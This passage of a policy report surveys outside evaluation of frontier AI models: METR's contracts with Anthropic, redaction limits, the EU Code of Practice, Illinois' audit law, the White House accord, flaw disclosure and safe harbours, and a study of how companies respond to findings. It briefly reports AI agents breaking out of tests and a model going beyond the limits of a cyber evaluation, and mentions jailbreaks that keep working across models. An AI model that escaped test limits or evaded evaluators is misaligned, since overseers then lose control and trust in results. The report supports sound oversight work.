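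| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with narrow limits on redaction | The company can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | In the Hugging Face investigation, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | METR's income comes from elsewhere, but its access and credits come from the company | The same is true of METR's work here |
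| Access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments | Employee-like access for a METR team | Transluce wrote that its terms were not comparable to an employee's |

Accenture's role is the hardest to reconcile with the letter, whose first condition bars evaluators from having other significant commercial business with frontier developers. That rule would exclude most large consulting firms, which are best able to supply hundreds of evaluators quickly. US law now similarly bars accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit.

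### Secrecy agreements and redaction

A secrecy agreement can stop an evaluator from publishing a finding, or even from revealing that the agreement exists. METR's agreements for its 2023 pilots covered everything. The letter's signatories want developers to limit the scope of such agreements and let evaluators publish the terms of their work. They also want evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board promptly and without anyone filtering what they say, which would help when a finding is too sensitive to publish.

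Some of METR's older contracts required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. The terms of its Frontier Risk Report dropped that requirement but still allowed undisclosed redactions.

For its autumn work at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose redactions. If a company removes the facts behind an alarming conclusion and readers don't know, they may assume that the evaluator had little evidence. But even readers who know about a redaction can't check the conclusion, as happened in November when Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

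Under the letter's third condition, a company could redact information only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's contract with METR allowed the company to redact any non-public information. The letter's narrower rule might not have changed much in November, though, because a lawyer could probably describe most of what Anthropic withheld as intellectual property.

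The signatories also want a time limit on the redaction process. That would stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely, but it wouldn't require the company to release the redacted material later. The signatories don't name anyone to settle disputes over whether a redaction is justified. A second organisation could do this if it saw both the redacted and unredacted versions, as METR did when it checked the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report.

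### Whether an invited evaluator can be a check

A developer that can't veto a report can still decline to invite the evaluator back. METR took this into account when it let companies withdraw from its first Frontier Risk Report without public notice. A reader commenting on METR's post about the report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also objects strongly to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, whose findings can send bankers to prison, and adds that societies mostly let an industry regulate itself where state control would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and games. Amodei says his industry's technology could threaten national security and human survival, which makes it a poor candidate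 for self-regulation.

This argument would hold even if everyone at METR were honest. A weak check can also do harm if the public and lawmakers mistake it for a strong one and stop asking for anything better. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools that seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

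In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The published terms give some reason for doubt, since Anthropic chose the evaluators and can redact parts of what they write.

METR's defenders can point out that it didn't claim the role Gyges says it can't fill. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier METR statement that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". The Forum's signatories likewise describe embedded evaluation as adding to other oversight rather than replacing it. This defense works better for METR than for Anthropic's plan, because it was Amodei who drew the comparison with banking.

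In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published an unwelcome finding about the company's early warning threshold, despite the free credits, the social ties and one colleague's job talks. This is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a finding threatened a major release, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. In Gujarat, the same auditors reported more or less truthfully depending on their incentives, so METR's good conduct so far is no reason to leave its incentives unchanged.

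Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, and that Anthropic could have given a professional auditor enforceable powers by contract. The review would be cheap and would help readers judge the social and financial ties. The contract would do more, especially if it ran for several years and required both sides to announce if it ended early. Anthropic could still decline to renew it unless the law required the company to admit evaluators.

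## What laws and government agreements require

As of December 2026, no US law in force required a developer to allow an outside audit. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in 2028. Several leading developers have promised to use outside evaluators as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which regulators have been able to enforce against them since August. A White House accord from September also calls for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it.

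| | EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Signatories with the most advanced models on the EU market | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same developers as in Illinois | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
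| What an outsider does | Tests the model for each systemic risk | Audits compliance with the law every year | Nothing compulsory | Assesses whether the company's controls work |
| Access | "Adequate" access to the model, information, time and computing | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | No right of access | No enforceable right |
| Who sees the result | The EU's AI Office | The public and state officials, with redactions | The public sees the developer's own summary | A committee of the company's board |
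| If things go wrong | The company must hold the model back if it judges the risk unacceptable; fines under the AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules | No legal penalty |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Audits from January 2028 | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in New York | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

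### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they do by following a voluntary code of practice. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

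Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test a model, in addition to running their own tests. The outside tests must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it riskier. This should exempt small updates but not a new flagship model. However, the developer makes the comparison itself and can use "light-weight" benchmarks. The reference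 model can also predate the Code, so it may never have gone through the Code's full assessment.

The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the missing evaluation to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

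Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as internal teams. Where appropriate, these include activations, gradients, a helpful-only model, relevant training data and past test results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. METR had only ten with Claude Opus 5.5. That doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its commitment, because the required standard, "adequate", is loose, the 20-day figure is an example, and METR wasn't the only outside tester.

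The developer still decides whether to proceed, and may do so only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it wrote itself. Otherwise it has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. An evaluator's bad result is evidence for that decision but can't block a release. The developer then sends the AI Office a report that includes any available findings from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It can redact only what national security law requires. The report is due by the day of release, but the office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest, so customers may already be using the model before the full report arrives.

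The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. This gives evaluators a stronger right to publish than METR had for its first Frontier Risk Report.

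The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. These penalties are for breaking the act, so a company that ignores Appendix 3.5 could still argue that it met its legal duties by other means.

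Three weeks later the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It was already under pressure to be more active. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of July's Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

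### The Illinois audit

Illinois' governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or evading human control.

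Every year, an independent auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with these duties, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The plan must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, but the company chooses them, so an auditor could find that it fully complied with a weak plan.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has a reason to compare a company's public statements with its private evidence. METR made this comparison in November for Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A claim worded that way might well pass an Illinois audit, because the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

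The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including the unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the law. The company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The law doesn't explicitly entitle the auditor to test a model. An audit based only on documents would give the auditor less technical access than AAL-1, the lowest assurance level.

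The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic couldn't hire Goodfire if Anthropic still owns a stake in it. It is less clear whether Accenture's business of helping companies adopt Claude would count as a financial interest. The law doesn't address an auditor's wish to be hired again the next year, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

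Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. State officials also get a redacted copy, so they may learn less from an audit than the EU's AI Office learns from a developer's own report.

Only Illinois's attorney general can seek a penalty, and the first penalty can't exceed $1 million. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue, while a 3% fine under the EU's rules would be $1.5 billion. A thorough audit could cost more than the fine for skipping one. Publicity will probably do more than the fine to make companies comply. The law doesn't let the state block a release because of a bad audit.

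### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The main difference is the audit requirement, which has no counterpart in either state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York require large developers to disclose how they assess and manage risk, including how far outside evaluators took part, but developers may lawfully report that none did.

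New York originally passed a similar audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Anthropic supported all three state laws.

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so developers can't easily avoid them. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but not a voluntary accord, and the federal rule must also require independent audits.

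### Early access for the US and UK institutes

Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States rely on agreements with developers. In 2023 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised the UK government early or priority access to their models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US institute test major new models before and after release. The institutes' red teaming has led companies to fix serious flaws, but these agreements don't give either institute the power to stop a release.

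Government testers can use secret intelligence that private evaluators will never see, which UK AISI gives as a reason for the state to run its own evaluations. In its first year, AISI focused on models likely to match or exceed the best existing ones. This makes sense for a small team but could miss a weaker model with unusually poor safeguards.

The federal government took on a larger role during 2026. In June, Amodei described an executive order by President Trump as an incremental move in that direction. The September accord then added an outside auditor hired by the company.

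### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed months of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests. Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
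2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it states that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

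The accord had no timetable until December, when the companies agreed on deadlines with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

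A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because no date has been set for finishing an audit. Anthropic already works with METR and Accenture, so it could argue that it met the requirement before the deadline was set. A company may have an auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards, which could raise questions under competition law.

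### Disclosure, licensed auditors or a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic first supported laws that required only disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the worst dangers. Disclosure would let evidence build up until lawmakers could write better rules.

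By June 2026 he thought that time had come, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous a model's hacking ability could be. He now proposes that third parties be required to test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. He compares this to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests set by a regulator. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism, which is a real danger when officials can stop a company from selling its main product.

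A power to block releases also makes testing errors more serious. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The government would block 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, and would let one dangerous model through. Under a disclosure law, the same false alarms would cause a company some embarrassment and require a written explanation. Before using a power to block, a government would need a second round of testing and a quick appeals process. It would also need a rule for models whose ability testers can't measure, as happened when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

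Blocking release also does not affect models that run only inside the company. The EU's Code covers development and internal use as well as release, but the company itself makes the judgement.

Amodei would accept testing either by a government agency or by private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Private firms could pay higher salaries and grow faster than an agency, and the risk of losing their licence would give them a reason to be careful. But a licence sets only a minimum standard, and developers could still pick the most lenient licensed firm unless the regulator assigned one. CDT also lists proposals for a single independent or semi-independent testing body, which would prevent companies from choosing their tester, but there might be no other team to notice that body's mistakes.

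Disclosure alone is cheaper and doesn't depend on agreement about what counts as safe, but the company writes the account and outsiders can't compare it with the evidence. Whistleblower protection helps a little. Illinois, for example, protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. But this only helps if an employee notices the problem and takes the personal risk of reporting it, while an annual audit happens even if nobody complains.

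### Cost and the shortage of auditors

The largest developers have little reason to object to audit fees. Even a $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the Illinois threshold, and far less for the companies that signed the White House accord. A delay of 20 business days could hurt them more, because rivals release models every few weeks, though testing during training would help. Smaller companies get some relief from the revenue threshold in Illinois and from the AI Office's help in the EU. This relief makes economic sense, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

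Finding people to do the assessments is harder. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that few outside organisations can do them rigorously and securely. If each of the accord's six signatories wanted a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, about as many as METR employs. The EU's evaluation unit also has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A sudden legal duty could bring in firms that know how to run an audit but not how to get a model's best performance in a test.

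interface, a European think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage. It argued that the EU's Code should require outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search finds nobody suitable. New evaluators would then know that customers existed and have a reason to enter the market. The final Code has a similar exception. interface also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, so that companies would trust them with confidential information. Under the Code as it stands, the developer explains to the AI Office why it considers its chosen evaluator qualified.

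Creating demand for evaluators makes sense if the rule leaves enough time for supply to catch up. Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, while the accord's signatories gave themselves less than a month after agreeing their deadlines. A firm can recruit and train people in 18 months, but in a few weeks companies can mostly just compete for existing evaluators or hire less qualified ones.

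### Box-ticking and rules that age

An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own plan may spend weeks confirming that documents exist and meetings took place. Worse, the audit could encourage the company to write a vaguer plan, because a promise to "monitor agents appropriately" is easier to keep than a promise to monitor 99.9% of them. The duty to publish the plan limits this somewhat, since critics can see when a company weakens it. Illinois also requires companies to publish a justification for any material change.

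Open-ended testing offers better protection than a fixed list of tests. The EU's Code requires it as part of a model's evaluation, to look for unexpected behaviour. Nobody can write a complete checklist for such a search, so the results depend on the evaluator's skill and the requirement is harder to enforce. A regulator can easily prove that a company skipped a specified test, but would struggle to prove that it didn't explore widely enough.

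The same trade-off affects how well rules work over time. Illinois' threshold of 10^26 operations is clear, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two thirds a year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take only about a ninth as many by January 2028, when the audits begin, and dangerous models could fall outside the law. The EU's Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods instead of naming particular tests, which lets the standard rise as methods improve. But companies and regulators can disagree about what is state of the art, especially when few people are qualified to judge.

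Lawmakers can also revise the numbers. Starting in 2029, the Illinois agency that administers the law must report on incidents every year and recommend any updates. That is slow for this industry. In June, Amodei worried that even the actions governments were taking were at least a year behind the technology, and Illinois' first audit reports are unlikely to appear until 2028.

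## What happens after an evaluator finds a problem

Most laws and agreements on outside testing specify who tests a model and who sees the result. Few require the developer to fix a particular flaw, tell the person who found it what happened, or show that the fix worked. The developer usually decides whether to do these things.

### From discovery to publication

A tester might find that a shopping assistant sometimes reveals another customer's address. They would first repeat the attempt to learn how often it works, save the whole exchange, and record which model version and product they used. They would then report the problem privately, because publishing the method immediately would let other people use it before the developer could respond.

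The developer's engineers next try to reproduce the failure. A language model's answers to the same input vary, whereas most software bugs produce the same fault each time. If the attack works 2% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has only a 33% chance of seeing it work at least once, and could easily dismiss a correct report. A 95% chance requires 149 attempts. A good report therefore gives the number of attempts as well as successes.

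Once engineers have confirmed the flaw, they might correct a setting, add a filter or retrain the model. These repairs take very different amounts of time, which is why OpenAI fixed one serious flaw in ChatGPT Agent within a business day but spent months strengthening its biology safeguards with UK AISI.

After a fix, someone has to repeat the attack, preferably the person who found it, who will know which variations to try. Variations matter because the fix may block only the wording in the report. Even if every attempt fails, the result only puts an upper limit on how often the attack still works.

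Publication comes last. The evaluator and the developer agree on a date and on what to leave out, often the exact prompt. Readers can still learn a lot from the affected versions, the severity, and the dates the problem was reported and fixed.

Sometimes the problem is in the test itself. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model went beyond the intended limits of a cyber evaluation. OpenAI attributed the incidents to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the growing abilities of its models. The evaluator may be responsible for fixing part of a problem like that.

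### Why software's rules fit AI less well

Security researchers developed *coordinated disclosure* for software. The researcher reports a flaw privately to the company that can fix it and publishes the details after an agreed time, usually 90 days. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all of them. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue, so everyone knows they are discussing the same one. The deadline discourages the company from ignoring the report, and publication gives customers a reason to install the fix.

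This works best when a flaw belongs to one product and has a definite fix. An attack on an AI model often works on other developers' models too, as the Gray Swan contest showed, so a repair by one company leaves the others exposed. A developer can train its model to refuse the wording in a report but can't list every other wording that would have the same effect.

When the 90 days are up, the researcher may therefore have a method that still works. Publishing it would help attackers, but staying silent would remove the pressure the deadline was meant to create. A reasonable compromise is to disclose on time that the flaw exists and how severe it is, but withhold the method. Customers would then know about the risk, though other experts couldn't check the claim.

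It can also be hard to tell whether a flaw is still there. Developers change their products without announcing it, so an attack that stops working after a week may have failed because of a deliberate fix, an unrelated update or chance. People may also disagree about whether there was a flaw. Whether a chatbot should answer a question about drug overdoses depends on the developer's policy and on who is asking, whereas nearly everyone would call a program broken if it showed strangers your password.

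An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over software companies because it can fix the model for every customer at once, without waiting for them to install anything. It loses this advantage if it publishes the weights.

### Researchers nobody invited

An invited evaluator has a contract and knows where to report a flaw, but an academic who finds the same flaw through an ordinary account may have broken the developer's terms of service just by looking for it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven companies and found that leading developers' terms ruled out independent research into most sensitive flaws. It also reported cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research.

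They withheld the details of most of these cases to protect the researchers, but they describe one involving an artist who had investigated what one publication called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and the company also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

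Evaluators' other worry is being sued. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone for accessing a computer without authorisation, and a section of US copyright law restricts bypassing technical protections. Companies had used such laws, or threatened to, against security researchers. Longpre and colleagues also point to OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, which alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. That is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an academic, since the newspaper was already suing it, but a cautious university lawyer might see a similar risk for academics.

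Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers respond by choosing milder subjects or by sharing their findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal conversations with one another and with other colleagues, and they acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who were put off the research altogether. It therefore can't show how much research the rules have prevented.

### A safe harbour from lawsuits and bans

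A safe harbour is a promise that someone who meets certain conditions won't face liability. In security research, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes it as an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith testing and won't take legal action over that testing. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two such promises, one covering lawsuits and the other account suspensions.

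Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research, and if someone else sued a researcher, it would make known that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and keep the details confidential for the agreed period. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their existing policies.

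A company's promise can't protect anyone from prosecution. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to create whatever the purpose. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This policy may not cover someone testing a chatbot for racial bias, because such bias isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

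The technical safe harbour would protect a researcher's account, and there are two ways to provide it. In the first, universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, give them access through their own keys, and answer for any misuse. The developer would no longer choose the researchers, though it could still partner only with organisations it expects to be friendly. In the second, a researcher who loses an account can appeal through a transparent process and get it back. More people could use this route, but they would have no access during the appeal.

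Attackers could claim to be researchers to escape lawsuits and bans. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on a person's conduct, judged afterwards, so a malicious user would get none. This is a good answer for lawsuits, which come after the event, but it is less convincing for bans. Bans have to come early to be useful, so a developer can't wait to see whether the account's owner files a report. Approval in advance therefore seems better for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, with appeals for everything else.

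Developers have been slow to adopt parts of the safe harbour proposal. In July 2023 leading companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but the Federation of American Scientists judged almost a year later that few had done so. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing policy to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though it remained somewhat unclear what this covered. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. In February 2025 Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that leading companies' terms still prohibited outside safety research.

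In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Developers no longer have to draft their own, but the safe harbour protects a researcher only if the developer adopts it. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have gone further by accepting the code's ban on retaliation.

### One report for several developers

A researcher with full legal protection still has to work out where to send a report. Longpre and others complained in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI flaw reporting was not streamlined and that reports did not pass easily between organisations. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and then built a free tool to address these problems.

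The 12 reporting systems collected very different information. OpenAI's form for security flaws had 7 fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Google divided attacks made through prompts into four categories and accepted reports of three through its vulnerability programme, while reports of the fourth went elsewhere. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed.

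Even a completed form often lacked the details engineers needed. A report that "Claude gave a dangerous answer" could refer to any of several models, each with different versions and modes, and the user might have reached the model through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name, or left the other details to an open text box.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the person answers yes to the last question, the normal process stops and FLARE-AI directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are required, and the longest version has about 30.

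The tool then produces a standard report that computers can read. The researcher can download it without leaving a copy on the tool's server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. If the report names a particular model, the tool suggests who should receive it. Keeping no central store also avoids creating a collection of unrepaired flaws that thieves would want to steal.

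Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before, which exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. These trials tested whether people could use the form, and Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several of the organisations they consulted have promised to connect their systems to the tool, but that doesn't oblige anyone to act on the reports. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence in their survey that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

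### Counting the responses

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) warned that policy proposals at the time failed to ensure that evaluation results led to meaningful action. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard, was the first large attempt to count what companies did with findings from outside evaluators.

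The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' published safety frameworks. Using these frameworks was a good choice because it is harder for companies to dismiss findings based on their own standards.

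The researchers then identified the findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk and looked for a company response to each. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers separately checked whether each adverse finding had influenced policy.

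| What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| No specific and proportionate response documented by the company | 154 | 86% of significant-risk findings |
| Some documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
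| Binding policy action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

The counts depend on several judgements about which careful people could disagree, such as whether a hazard is credible or whether a new filter is a proportionate response. Casper is also not neutral, since he led the 2024 paper that argued for giving auditors much more than black-box access. But a great many judgements would have to change to reverse the main result. Companies had documented a sufficient response to only 25 of the 179 findings, and that number would have to more than triple to reach half.

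### What a missing response can mean

The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, and the study doesn't establish whether companies ignored them. A finding is counted this way even if the company fixed the flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without mentioning who found the flaw.

The possible error is large. If companies publicly credit the finder for every fix, the 25 documented responses mean they fixed only 14% of the 179 significant findings. If they do so for one fix in three, the responses imply about 75 fixes, or 42%. If they do so for one in seven, they could have fixed nearly all of the findings. We can't determine from the count alone which of these is closest to the truth.

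Companies have reasons not to announce a fix. An announcement draws attention to the flaw while variants of the attack may still work, and a plaintiff could later quote it in court. A single improvement may also address many findings at once. OpenAI publicly credited UK AISI's testers, for example, but an outsider couldn't match each of their reports to a fix. But fixing a well-publicised flaw is good publicity, so we might expect a company to mention it. Silence is therefore some evidence, but not very strong evidence, that the company hasn't fixed the flaw.

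Relying on published reports could bias the count in either direction. Evaluators may leave out problems that a company fixed before publication, as Anthropic did with many of METR's objections to its 2025 sabotage report. These omissions would make companies look less responsive than they are. Confidentiality agreements can keep other findings private, including some that the company never fixed. Companies had also had less than three months to respond to the newest findings when the study came out.

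Rerunning the original tests on current models would settle much of this. If the flaw is still there, the company hasn't fixed it, whatever it has published. Struppek and colleagues, for example, found that an old jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek's next model. If the flaw is gone, customers are safer, though nobody can be sure the report was the reason.

The Belfer Center team's conclusion is more cautious than the headline figure. The team found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. This holds even if companies have quietly fixed most of the flaws, because customers and regulators still have no way to know.

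### Duties to respond in other industries

Casper and his co-authors also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes could make AI companies respond more consistently. US law has examples of such duties.

In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order changes. When it sends the transport secretary a safety recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none, and the reply is available to the public. The Federal Aviation Administration can then issue a directive that aircraft operators must follow. Most AI evaluators have no comparable link to a regulator, which may help explain why only one of the 211 adverse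 findings led to binding action.

A Food and Drug Administration inspector who finds problems at a drug factory gives the managers a written list before leaving. The company has to reply within 15 business days if it wants the agency to consider its response before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The agency normally publishes these letters. Inspectors can return to check whether the company fixed the problems.

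A rule in US finance balances confidentiality with pressure to fix problems. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board criticises an accounting firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism confidential for 12 months. It publishes the criticism only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem to the board's satisfaction by then.

A duty to reply would be the least burdensome of these for AI. Developers would have to state by a fixed date whether they had fixed each serious flaw, planned to fix it, or had decided not to, and why. The Belfer researchers' 179 significant findings average about four a month across the industry, so there would be little paperwork. A formal duty would probably attract more reports, though, and someone would have to filter them. Companies might also send vague replies. The transportation board handles this by publicly rating whether responses to its recommendations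 are acceptable, and AI evaluators could do the same.

The finance rule would need to change before anyone applied it to jailbreaks, because publishing a working attack after 12 months would punish the developer by putting other people at risk. A regulator could instead disclose that a serious flaw remained unfixed, which product it affected and how long the developer had known. Customers could then decide whether to keep using the product, and attackers would learn much less than from the attack itself.

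## How laboratories test each other's models and exchange findings

A flaw in one company's model is often in its competitors' models too, so reports of it are useful to other developers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The same year, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange more sensitive findings in private.

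### The exercise of 2025

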